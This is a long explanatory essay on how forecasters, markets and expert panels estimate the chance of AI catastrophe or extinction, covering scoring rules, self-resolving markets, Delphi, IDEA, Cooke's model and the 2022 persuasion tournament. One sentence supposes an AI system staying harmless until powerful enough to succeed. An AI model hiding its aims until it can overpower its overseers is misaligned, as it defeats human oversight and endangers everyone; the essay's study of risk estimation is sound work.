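Extinction creates a separate problem because a "yes" contract pays only if its owner is dead, so it is worth nothing to her however likely extinction is. A "no" contract pays in every future in which she could spend the money. If traders thought only about payouts, the "yes" price would be close to zero whether the true chance of extinction was 0.1% or 50%. Locked capital tends to push the prices of unlikely events too high, while the missing payout pushes the price of extinction too low, and traders and readers can't tell from the price alone which error is larger.

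Scores have the same bias. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of human extinction by 2100. If humanity survives, an honest forecast earns a Metaculus Baseline score of about 68, while the lowest forecast the site allows, 0.1%, earns 99.9. If humanity doesn't survive, she never sees her score. Entering 0.1% therefore maximizes the only score she could see, so the scoring rule is no longer proper.

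One way around this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who considers human extinction from AI likely. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky can spend the $100 before any extinction, and Caplan is repaid only in a world where money is still useful.

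The bet works like a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which the borrower never repays if the world ends. If Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at 2% above inflation, he would come out ahead on average only if the chance of doom by 2030 exceeded about 35%. If he could otherwise borrow only at 5.5% above inflation, the bet would be worth taking at any probability above zero. Readers therefore can't infer his beliefs from the bet without knowing his borrowing rate. The lender also has to trust the borrower to pay, which is reasonable between two public figures over 13 years but much harder between strangers over 74.

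Platforms can also ask about disasters that most people would survive. Beard and colleagues mention a proposal by the catastrophe modeler Gordon Woo to take account of near misses when estimating rare risks, because so few of the disasters themselves are on record. For AI, a near-miss question could be whether it will cause a disaster that kills a million people by 2040. Traders could collect their winnings, and the question would resolve much sooner than one about 2100.

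Estimating the risk of extinction from a market on a near miss also requires knowing how often such a smaller disaster would go on to kill everyone, which the market doesn't measure. Suppose the market gives the smaller disaster an 8% chance. If one in twenty such disasters would kill everyone, the risk of extinction by that route is 0.4%. If half of them would, it is 4%. The market also misses any scenario in which an AI system stays harmless until it is powerful enough to succeed, since there would be no smaller disaster beforehand.

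### Interest rates as a forecast

In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at long-term interest rates, where investors already have enormous sums at stake on the distant future. People save so that they will have money later. If they expect AI either to make everyone much richer or to kill everyone, they have less reason to save, and borrowers have to offer more interest to attract their money. A standard economic formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, includes both effects:

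r = ρ + δ + γg

Here ρ measures people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected yearly growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years.

This approach partly avoids the payout problem, since someone who expects the world to end can borrow and spend now. But interest rates are a poor measure of small risks. A 20% chance of extinction spread evenly over 30 years would raise the real rate by about 0.7 percentage points. A 1% chance would raise it by about 0.03 points, which nobody could distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or an ageing population. If γ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% would add 8 points. A large jump in rates would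 therefore be more likely to reflect expectations of rapid growth than fear of extinction.

Investors also might not correct an interest rate that was too low. Someone who foresees extinction can bet against long-term bonds, but she profits only if other investors come to agree with her while there is still time to spend the money. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because people who expect AI to take their jobs and send most income to the owners of capital might save more, which would push rates down. Low rates are some evidence that investors as a group don't expect AI to transform the world soon, but not that they have thought about it carefully.

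### Deciding whether AGI has arrived

Someone also has to decide whether the event in a question has happened. Metaculus handles this for AGI by specifying tests. One question is "When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" The system must convince judges that it is human in a Turing test, do well on a language-understanding test and the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A second question omits "weakly" and has harder tests, including assembling a complicated model car from instructions.

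On 26 July 2026, the Metaculus question list showed a forecast of August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second, with about 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters respectively. At least some of the four-year gap comes from the definitions, because the second question requires robotics. An AI system could outperform every human scientist and still not meet its criteria if it lacked adequate robotic hardware. Neither date is a forecast for ASI or an indication of whether the system would be dangerous.

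Specific tests make a question easier to settle, but they may stop matching what people care about. A system might pass all the tests without being generally intelligent, or meet most people's idea of AGI years before anyone runs the full set. A looser definition stays closer to the concept, but forecasters can then agree about the technology and still disagree about whether it counts as AGI. They have to predict both what AI will be able to do and how the platform's staff will interpret the wording.

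### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

If nobody can check the outcome, a platform can score people against each other. *Save 2050* calls this an "artificial anchor" and argues that market rules alone can't handle distant and vaguely worded predictions. The version that researchers have studied most directly for questions nobody can resolve is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues designed for that purpose in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Forecasters earn more the closer they get to that median.

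The hope is that forecasters will do best by answering honestly. If the other group is carefully trying to find the truth, the best way to predict its answer is to look for the truth yourself. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

However, truth isn't the only possible Schelling point. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do serious research and answer 500 million, all do a quick search and answer 100 million, or all answer zero without trying. Once everyone expects one of these answers, nobody gains by giving a different one.

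The paper shows that the careful answer is the only stable one if three conditions hold. Everyone must know that at least one forecaster will always make a serious effort, the prize must be large enough to make that effort worthwhile, and forecasters must expect everyone who investigates carefully to reach the same answer. The last condition is implausible for ASI, where well-informed people still disagree by a factor of a hundred or more after long debate. A forecaster who privately believes the risk is 20%, but expects the other group's median to be 2%, does best by entering 2%.

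A forecaster who only wants to match the others has a similar incentive to ignore an important article that nobody else has read. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%.

In a June 2021 test of the method, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy. A second, the reciprocal group, could win them for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy, usually on questions that resolve within about a year. A control group had prizes drawn at random. The median error score was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and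 −0.34 for the controls, where lower is better. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

This shows that people can work about as hard to match experts as to match reality when the questions are short-term and the experts are known to be good, but not that the experts would be good at forecasting the end of the world.

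In a second study, two separate teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 government policies would change the number of American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies' effects for 2020 similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, which Karger and colleagues take as a sign of reliability. But agreement between teams is weak evidence of accuracy when both can make the same mistake, and the forecasters' estimates of total deaths were much too low. In August 2020, their combined median was 280,000 deaths for that year and about 110,000 for 2021. Nearly 379,000 people died in 2020, and almost 317,000 more had died in 2021 by the end of September.

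In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants also said they had sometimes entered numbers that differed from their exact beliefs, although the average difference was only about 15%.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues for using reciprocal scoring on existential risk, alongside ordinary accuracy scores where outcomes are available. It also suggests measuring how well people predict which explanations and safety measures others will find valuable. Rewarding effort this way is useful, but it doesn't independently check whether the whole community is wrong.

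### Peer prediction

Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods meant to reward honesty by comparing people's answers. An older example, the Bayesian truth serum, asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Karger and colleagues cite a study in which this method made people more honest in online surveys.

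The simplest peer-prediction scheme pays people whenever they agree, so everyone could answer "yes" to everything and collect the full reward. A method called correlated agreement avoids this by comparing answers across several questions. It rewards two people for agreeing on the same question and subtracts a penalty if their answers to two different questions also agree. People who always answer "yes" agree in both cases, so they gain nothing. To earn money, two people must give answers that vary from question to question in similar ways, which is easiest if both are responding to the facts.

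Mandal, Radanović and Parkes tried this in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* (2020), with 891 online workers and 18 questions about sport, politics, the economy and entertainment. They paid one group for accuracy at the end, another daily for correlated agreement, and a third through a mixture of the two. They paid a fourth group for accuracy and also ranked its members daily using peer prediction.

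Workers who received daily payments updated their forecasts more often, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups, whose average scores ranged from 0.717 to 0.726, where 1 is perfect. On easy questions, daily payments reduced the accuracy of the combined forecast under some pooling rules, possibly because they encouraged people to change answers that were already good.

The experiment lasted one week, despite the paper's title. It suggests that feedback from peers could keep people engaged with a question that resolves in 2100, but gives little reason to expect better forecasts. Correlated agreement also requires several questions to compare, so a platform couldn't use it on a single question about extinction.

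### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that needs no outcome at all. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and enter their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The final forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. If a forecaster moved the market from p to q, her payment is

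b × [r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

where b sets the size of the stakes. This is the logarithmic market scoring rule with r in place of a definite yes or no. Suppose b is $100 and a forecaster moves the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 10%. If the final forecast is 12%, she earns about $3.60. If it is 4%, she loses about $2.40. The last few people receive a flat fee, because they have too few successors for the comparison to be fair.

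The final forecaster's prediction is a reasonable substitute for the truth because she has seen everyone else's forecasts and has her own evidence. But an early forecaster might gain by misleading her. The solution is to have enough people with fresh evidence forecast in between that any single false report has little effect on her prediction.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if everyone else is honest, each forecaster does best by being honest too. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, care only about their average winnings and start from the same prior, and that their evidence is independent given the true answer. People who forecast ASI risk have very different priors and mostly draw on the same evidence.

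The number of forecasters required can also be large. If each forecaster's private evidence points to the right answer 60% of the time, the paper's formula shows that about 149 later forecasters are enough to guarantee that an early forecaster's expectation of the final forecast is within one percentage point of her own honest probability. If the evidence is right 80% of the time, 21 are enough. Evidence about ASI is probably closer to the 60% case.

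Honesty is also only one of the stable outcomes. Another is for everyone to enter the same number regardless of their evidence, since nobody can then gain by doing otherwise. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this less plausible because it pays nothing, while honest forecasting pays something. But a person who wants the public to see a particular number may not care about the payment. In an ordinary market, someone who pushes the price away from the truth loses money to whoever corrects it, but in a market that settles on its own forecasts, correcting the price earns no profit if the manipulation lasts until the end.

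There is little experimental evidence on markets that settle on their own prices. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, compared them with ordinary markets that were identical in other respects and found their average accuracy practically equivalent. Participants may have taken the questions at face value, which would be encouraging if people still did so when the stakes were high. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, is more sceptical and compares these markets to a financial bubble with no underlying value. It also discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which organisers settled at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market correctly predicted 75% of the results, but the traders had believed they were in an ordinary market, so their success isn't evidence that self-resolving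 markets work. Srinivasan and colleagues say that testing their own market design is the most important next step.

### Mistaking a forecast of opinion for a forecast of events

A forecast about other people's judgements is easy to misread, even when people answer honestly. The Forecasting Research Institute gave LEAP, its panel of AI experts and other forecasters, three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves difficult scientific problems by itself. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the actual level of progress.

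The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress when it published the results in November 2025. Critics pointed out that the question had asked for a share of votes. By the same logic, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote would mean she has a 55% chance of winning, even though a lead of that size might make her almost certain to win.

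Suppose one panellist is sure that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. She answers 23%, although she sees no chance that a majority will choose it. Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. She also answers 23% if she reports the average share she expects, but zero if she reports the most likely share. Readers can't tell from the published figure which of these beliefs the panellists held.

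A researcher at the institute defended the format as a way to reward accuracy on a question with no objective answer. But by 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The votes in 2030 will also depend on how panellists read the descriptions. One critic thought even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, while the researcher said some respondents believed AI had already reached it.

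## How does structured elicitation draw a probability from a group of experts?

The LEAP panel's 23% was hard to interpret because of how the organisers worded one question. Structured elicitation tries to prevent such problems by deciding, before anyone gives a number, who the experts are, what each question means, when the experts may talk to one another and how the organisers will combine their answers. Three widely used procedures are Delphi, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, by Soares, Colson and colleagues, compares these three and two others for decisions about healthcare.

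### What goes wrong in surveys and meetings

People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. A survey that quotes an estimate of AI risk before asking respondents for their own could have the same effect.

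Experts also tend to be overconfident, giving ranges that are too narrow and miss the truth more often than they expect. Meetings make this worse if everyone follows the most confident speaker. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites evidence that more confident individuals are no more accurate on average.

Vague wording can hide disagreement. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia. When one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

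### Delphi

Researchers at RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s to pool experts' judgments without the pressures of a meeting. The organiser sends each expert the same questions, and the experts reply privately with estimates and reasons. The organiser then sends everyone a summary without names, typically giving the median, the spread and the main arguments. Each expert can then revise their estimate. This repeats until the answers stop changing much, often after two or three rounds, and the organiser usually reports the final median.

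Suppose eight of nine experts give an AI catastrophe a probability between 1% and 3%, and the ninth gives 30% because she knows of a weakness in the security of AI companies. In a simple survey, the median would not reflect her evidence. In a Delphi exercise, the others read her argument and may raise their estimates. But she also sees their estimates, and may lower hers to 10% just to be closer to the group. Convergence could therefore mean that the experts have shared what they know, or only that the outliers have given in to the majority.

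Delphi's record is fairly good on questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 2001 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Delphi groups were also more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many of these studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are better evidence about group dynamics than about forecasting new technology. Beard and colleagues still recommend that researchers on existential risk use Delphi and related methods more widely, since most of the alternatives in use are weaker.

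### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It keeps Delphi's private estimates but adds a discussion in which the experts can question one another directly. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend 10 to 20 participants, although they cite evidence that accuracy improves only slightly beyond 6 to 12.

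**Investigate.** Before the exercise, at least two specialists check the draft questions for ambiguity. Each expert then researches and answers the questions. They may consult anyone outside the panel but not each other. The organisers hold back background data until after this first round because the experts might anchor on it.

To estimate a quantity, each expert gives four numbers in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within their range. Asking for the extremes first makes people consider why the answer might be very low or very high before they make a best guess. The confidence level should be at least 50%, since a lower one means the expert thinks the truth is probably outside their own range.

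The organisers then rescale the ranges so that everyone's has the same confidence level, usually 80% or 90%. If B is the best guess, L the lowest value, U the highest, C the stated confidence and S the standard level, the new range runs from

B − (B − L) × S/C to B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert predicts how many serious security breaches AI companies will report next year. She gives a lowest value of 10, a highest of 40 and a best guess of 20, and says she is 60% confident that the true number falls within her range. Her range is then converted to 80% confidence, which widens it to about 7 to 47. She chooses the original confidence level herself because research cited by Hemming and colleagues shows that people are less overconfident when they do.

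For the probability of a single event, such as an AI catastrophe by 2100, experts give only their lowest, highest and best estimates. They don't give a confidence level because it would be a probability about a probability, which few people can state sensibly.

In the discussion step, the experts see everyone's answers under code names. A facilitator picks out contrasting estimates and asks the group what could make the true value that high or that low. The aim is to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to reach a consensus.

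**Estimate and aggregate.** The experts answer again in private, and the organisers combine the final answers mathematically. Most IDEA exercises average the lowest values, the best guesses and the highest values separately.

Averaging ranges this way can produce a range that nobody believes. If one expert gives a range of 0 to 10 and another gives 90 to 100, the average is 45 to 55, which both consider implausible. An alternative is to turn each expert's answers into a probability distribution and average the distributions, which here gives two separate peaks. Hemming and colleagues report that averaging ranges performed poorly by comparison in large tests on past elicitations, including a set of 73 studies held at Delft University of Technology. They still use it because it is quick and makes no assumptions about the shape of anyone's distribution. The choice of method could matter more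 for ASI than for most topics, because many experts are either very worried or hardly worried at all.

### Does discussion help?

Hemming and colleagues describe an exercise in which experts estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish were on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, and the remaining guess was high enough to raise the mean to 10.16. After discussion, only three people changed their answers, and the mean fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. The discussion corrected a bad estimate, but taking the median of the original answers would also have removed most of the error.

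Larger tests are encouraging too. *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) found that IDEA did well on geopolitical questions compared with an equally weighted average and a prediction market. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, five groups of five people used IDEA to judge whether 25 published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies, and classified 84% correctly. All five groups held a discussion, so the result doesn't show how much the discussion contributed.

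Discussion has had much less effect on forecasts of existential risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters exchanged arguments for four months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with incentives to share their best ones, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

The format may be partly to blame. Participants discussed their forecasts in written comments. One of them, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled that feedback often took more than a week and that his teammates were about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. But a better format might not have helped much. In a later project, people with opposing views spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject, and Karger told 80,000 Hours that they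 understood each other's arguments by the end but still converged very little. Discussion seems to work best when someone has misread the question or missed a fact, as in the starfish exercise. Disagreements about ASI often come from different assumptions about how the world works, which are harder to correct.

### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, designed a procedure that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

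For each test question, an expert gives three numbers: a value she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value she thinks it has a 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Her calibration score is

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

where N is the number of test questions, pᵢ are the four expected shares and sᵢ are the shares of true answers that actually fell in each interval. The symbol χ²₃ stands for a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard distribution for measuring how far results differ from what theory predicts. C is therefore roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. It is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for a very poor one.

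An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke also measures how informative the answers are. For each question, the information score is

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the whole scale that each interval covers. The scale for a question runs slightly beyond the lowest and highest values that anyone on the panel gave. Narrower ranges score higher, and the expert's overall score is her average across questions. Her weight before the organisers rescale everyone's weights to add up to 1 is

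w = C × I if C is at least α, and 0 if it is not

where α is a cutoff that excludes badly calibrated experts.

Suppose two experts answer 20 test questions, and both always put their medians at the centre of the scale. Expert A's range from the 5% to the 95% value always covers the middle half of the scale, and expert B's always covers the middle fifth. A perfectly calibrated expert would expect two of the 20 answers to fall outside her range. Four answers fall outside A's range, and six fall outside B's.

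| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each interval | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 3, 7, 7, 3 |
| Calibration, C | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Information, I | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| C × I | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Final weight | 66% | 34% |

B's answers are about three times as informative as A's, but A gets nearly twice as much weight as B because she is much better calibrated. If A then estimates a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe and B estimates 20%, the weighted average is about 8.2%, compared with 11% if they had equal weight.

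These invented results also show how much the combined estimate can depend on a few questions. Two more misses by B on unrelated questions would have reduced the estimated risk of catastrophe by more than two-thirds. Eight of her answers would then have fallen outside her range, two more in each direction than A's, and her calibration would have dropped to 0.006. Her weight would have been about 3%, and the combined probability about 2.5%. With a cutoff of 0.05, she would have had no weight and the combined probability would have been 2%.

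### The dispute over performance weights

Weights will look better than they are if researchers test them on the same questions they used to set them. In a fairer test, researchers set the weights using some of the questions and check the combined forecasts on the rest. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen applied a test of this kind to earlier studies and found that performance-based weights had no consistent advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time was unfair to his method, because removing a question raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it.

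Abigail Colson and Cooke published a larger test in 2017, using 33 studies that clients had commissioned since 2006. When they tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them, performance weighting did better in 26. This would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good.

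However, those wins were on a score that multiplies calibration by information. On calibration alone, performance weighting did worse than equal weighting on the new questions. It won overall because its ranges were much narrower. An engineer who needs a usable estimate can reasonably accept that trade, but a government preparing for the worst might prefer a wider range that is more likely to include the truth. One of the two authors invented the method, although anyone can recheck the data.

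### Test questions for superintelligence

The classical model works best when the test questions resemble the question of interest. An expert on volcanoes can answer test questions about past eruptions, but there are no past superintelligences to ask about. Organisers could instead ask about AI benchmarks, the cost of computer chips or the number of security incidents next year, but someone could forecast all of these well without knowing whether people could control a superintelligence.

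Weighting experts by their test scores could also bias the risk estimate downward. Most things change little in a year, so short-term test questions tend to reward people who expect little change. These people may also be less likely to expect an AI catastrophe. If so, the weighting would lower the estimate even if test scores did not predict who was right about ASI.

There is some evidence that skill doesn't transfer reliably even between long-range questions. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

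In defense of testing, Hemming and colleagues argue that when nobody can check the real answers, carefully designed test questions are still the best way to find out whether experts can apply their knowledge and express it as numbers. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call for calibrated elicitation in assessments of advanced AI, but count making it scalable among the unsolved research problems. A modest use of tests would be to exclude only people who do very badly, which assumes much less than using the results to set each expert's exact weight. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time on questions about AI, her range for ASI risk probably doesn't deserve much trust.

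Another reply is to check whether an expert's probabilities are consistent with each other, which doesn't depend on the outcome. For instance, her probability of extinction by 2100 can't be lower than her probability of extinction by 2050. Researchers have found that giving more weight to consistent forecasters can improve accuracy on general-knowledge and statistical questions, though even a perfectly consistent forecaster can be completely wrong.

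Reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends, could also supply the weights. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the people in the persuasion tournament who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Using these scores as weights would therefore have lowered the estimates, but it's hard to know whether it would have made them more accurate. People often assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose views were typical of the group would have an advantage.

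Organisers who use performance weights for ASI should therefore also publish the equally weighted result. Readers can then compare the two to see how much the estimate depends on the choice of test questions.

### Very small probabilities

Most people have little experience distinguishing one small probability from another. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. By his account, when an interviewer asked her for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, she described herself as an optimist and said it was not zero but "maybe like 15%".

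Errors in small probabilities also don't cancel out when averaged, because an estimate can't go below zero but can be far too high. Suppose 990 people think an event has a one-in-a-million chance, and ten others misread the question and answer 50%. The mean is 0.5%, which is 5,000 times what nearly everyone believes. The median avoids this problem unless most people make the same mistake.

The Forecasting Research Institute found how large such a mistake could be when it surveyed the public alongside its persuasion tournament. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, describes the 912 respondents as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. They first gave their answers as percentages. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning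 strike (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Median probability by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for all causes fell by a factor of 750,000, and the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. No argument about AI has been shown to change people's estimates by nearly as much.

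It is unclear how much of the change came from using odds, because the examples changed at the same time. Many of the examples were very unlikely events and may have anchored people's answers. When the researchers later removed the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger pointed out that these people might have been badly calibrated, or might have just wanted to say the risk was very low and picked a number that seemed to express that. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested showing the same examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, to separate the effect of the odds format from that of the examples.

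By September 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or AI experts. An employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them because most experts already had views and superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would matter. The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. A format that reduced this tenfold would have brought it to 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

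Researchers can test question formats on rare events whose frequencies are known, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. A format that produces more accurate answers about these events may also work better for extinction. Karger said in 2024 that an experiment led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov had found some formats more accurate than others, but it had collected only a few hundred people's forecasts and he wasn't sure the result would hold up. Even a successful format would have a limit, because people can learn that lightning kills about one person in 300,000, but no similar figure shows whether the risk from ASI is closer to that or to a coin toss.

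Cooke's test questions don't solve this either. They check only 5%, 50% and 95% values, so an expert could pass them perfectly without being able to tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million one. Breaking the event into a chain of more likely steps, as Bayesian networks do, lets experts work with more familiar probabilities, but small errors in each step can multiply.

### Who counts as an expert?

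Nobody has experience of ASI, so organisers have to decide which related knowledge matters. Machine-learning researchers know how current systems work, but many have never studied how one might escape human control. AI safety researchers have studied that question, but often chose their careers because they were already worried about AI. Specialists in computer security, war or government understand other parts of the problem, and superforecasters have experience in estimating probabilities.

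Hemming and colleagues note that age, publications, professional memberships and peer recommendations are poor guides to which experts will give accurate estimates. Past performance on closely related tasks is the best guide but is rarely available. They therefore advise organisers to accept anyone who can understand the questions and to make the group as diverse as possible.

People who care about a subject are more likely to agree to spend weeks forecasting it. Suppose 1,000 researchers could join a panel. A hundred of them think the chance of an AI catastrophe is 30%, and the other 900 think it is 1%. The mean is 3.9% and the median is 1%. If half of the worried researchers accept the invitation but only 5% of the others do, the panel has 50 worried members and 45 unworried ones. This selection alone raises the mean to about 16% and the median to 30%.

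The persuasion tournament may have had this problem. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, where many people consider AI a major threat to humanity. The experts also dropped out more often (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). One commenter suggested that the experts who signed up and stayed might be unusually open to unconventional ideas, and therefore more likely to accept arguments for extinction this century.

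Recruitment through personal contacts can have a similar effect. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* used IDEA to identify issues involving AI and human enhancement. The project team recruited 33 participants from its own contacts and other experts' suggestions. The team tried to balance the panel across fields from philosophy to the armed forces, but people from different fields who know one another may still share a view of the future.

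But interest in AI risk isn't necessarily a source of error. People who study earthquakes worry about them more than most people do, partly because they know more. Some researchers may have joined the effective altruism community because they had examined the arguments about AI and found them convincing. Excluding them would remove some of the people who have thought longest about the question and bias the group in the other direction.

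Organisers can at least measure the problem by inviting a random sample from a defined group, such as everyone who published at a major AI conference, and asking those who decline for a single quick estimate. They can also record each participant's views before the exercise and publish separate results for each kind of expert. The commenter who suspected that the tournament's experts were unusually open to unconventional ideas proposed recruiting academics from unrelated fields who would commit just as much time. If these academics ended up as worried as the AI experts, it would be more likely that the experts' high estimates reflect the kind of person who volunteers than their specialist knowledge.

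## What have expert panels and tournaments estimated for AI catastrophe?

Since 2022, forecasters have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe in a tournament, an eight-week debate and a monthly panel, and thousands of AI researchers have answered surveys about it. Median estimates for the worst outcomes by 2100 run from 0.12% to 20%. Some of that spread is because organisers asked about different events, but the lowest and highest medians came from the same question.

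### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two numbers, but she also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and most of the others studied dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics.

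The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage they worked in mixed teams, and in the fourth they read other teams' arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout. The institute used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030 and gave prizes for good written explanations. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to let them converge on good predictions.

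AI experts and superforecasters did not converge in their estimates. The median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. For extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.38%.

The groups disagreed about how soon the danger would arrive as well as how large it was, and their forecasts were even further apart, in relative terms, for the near future. The AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030, 35 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. For catastrophe by 2100, the experts' estimate was less than six times the superforecasters'.

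Superforecasters estimated a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, almost twice their estimate for AI, but they thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Although the superforecasters' estimates were low, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce these dangers.

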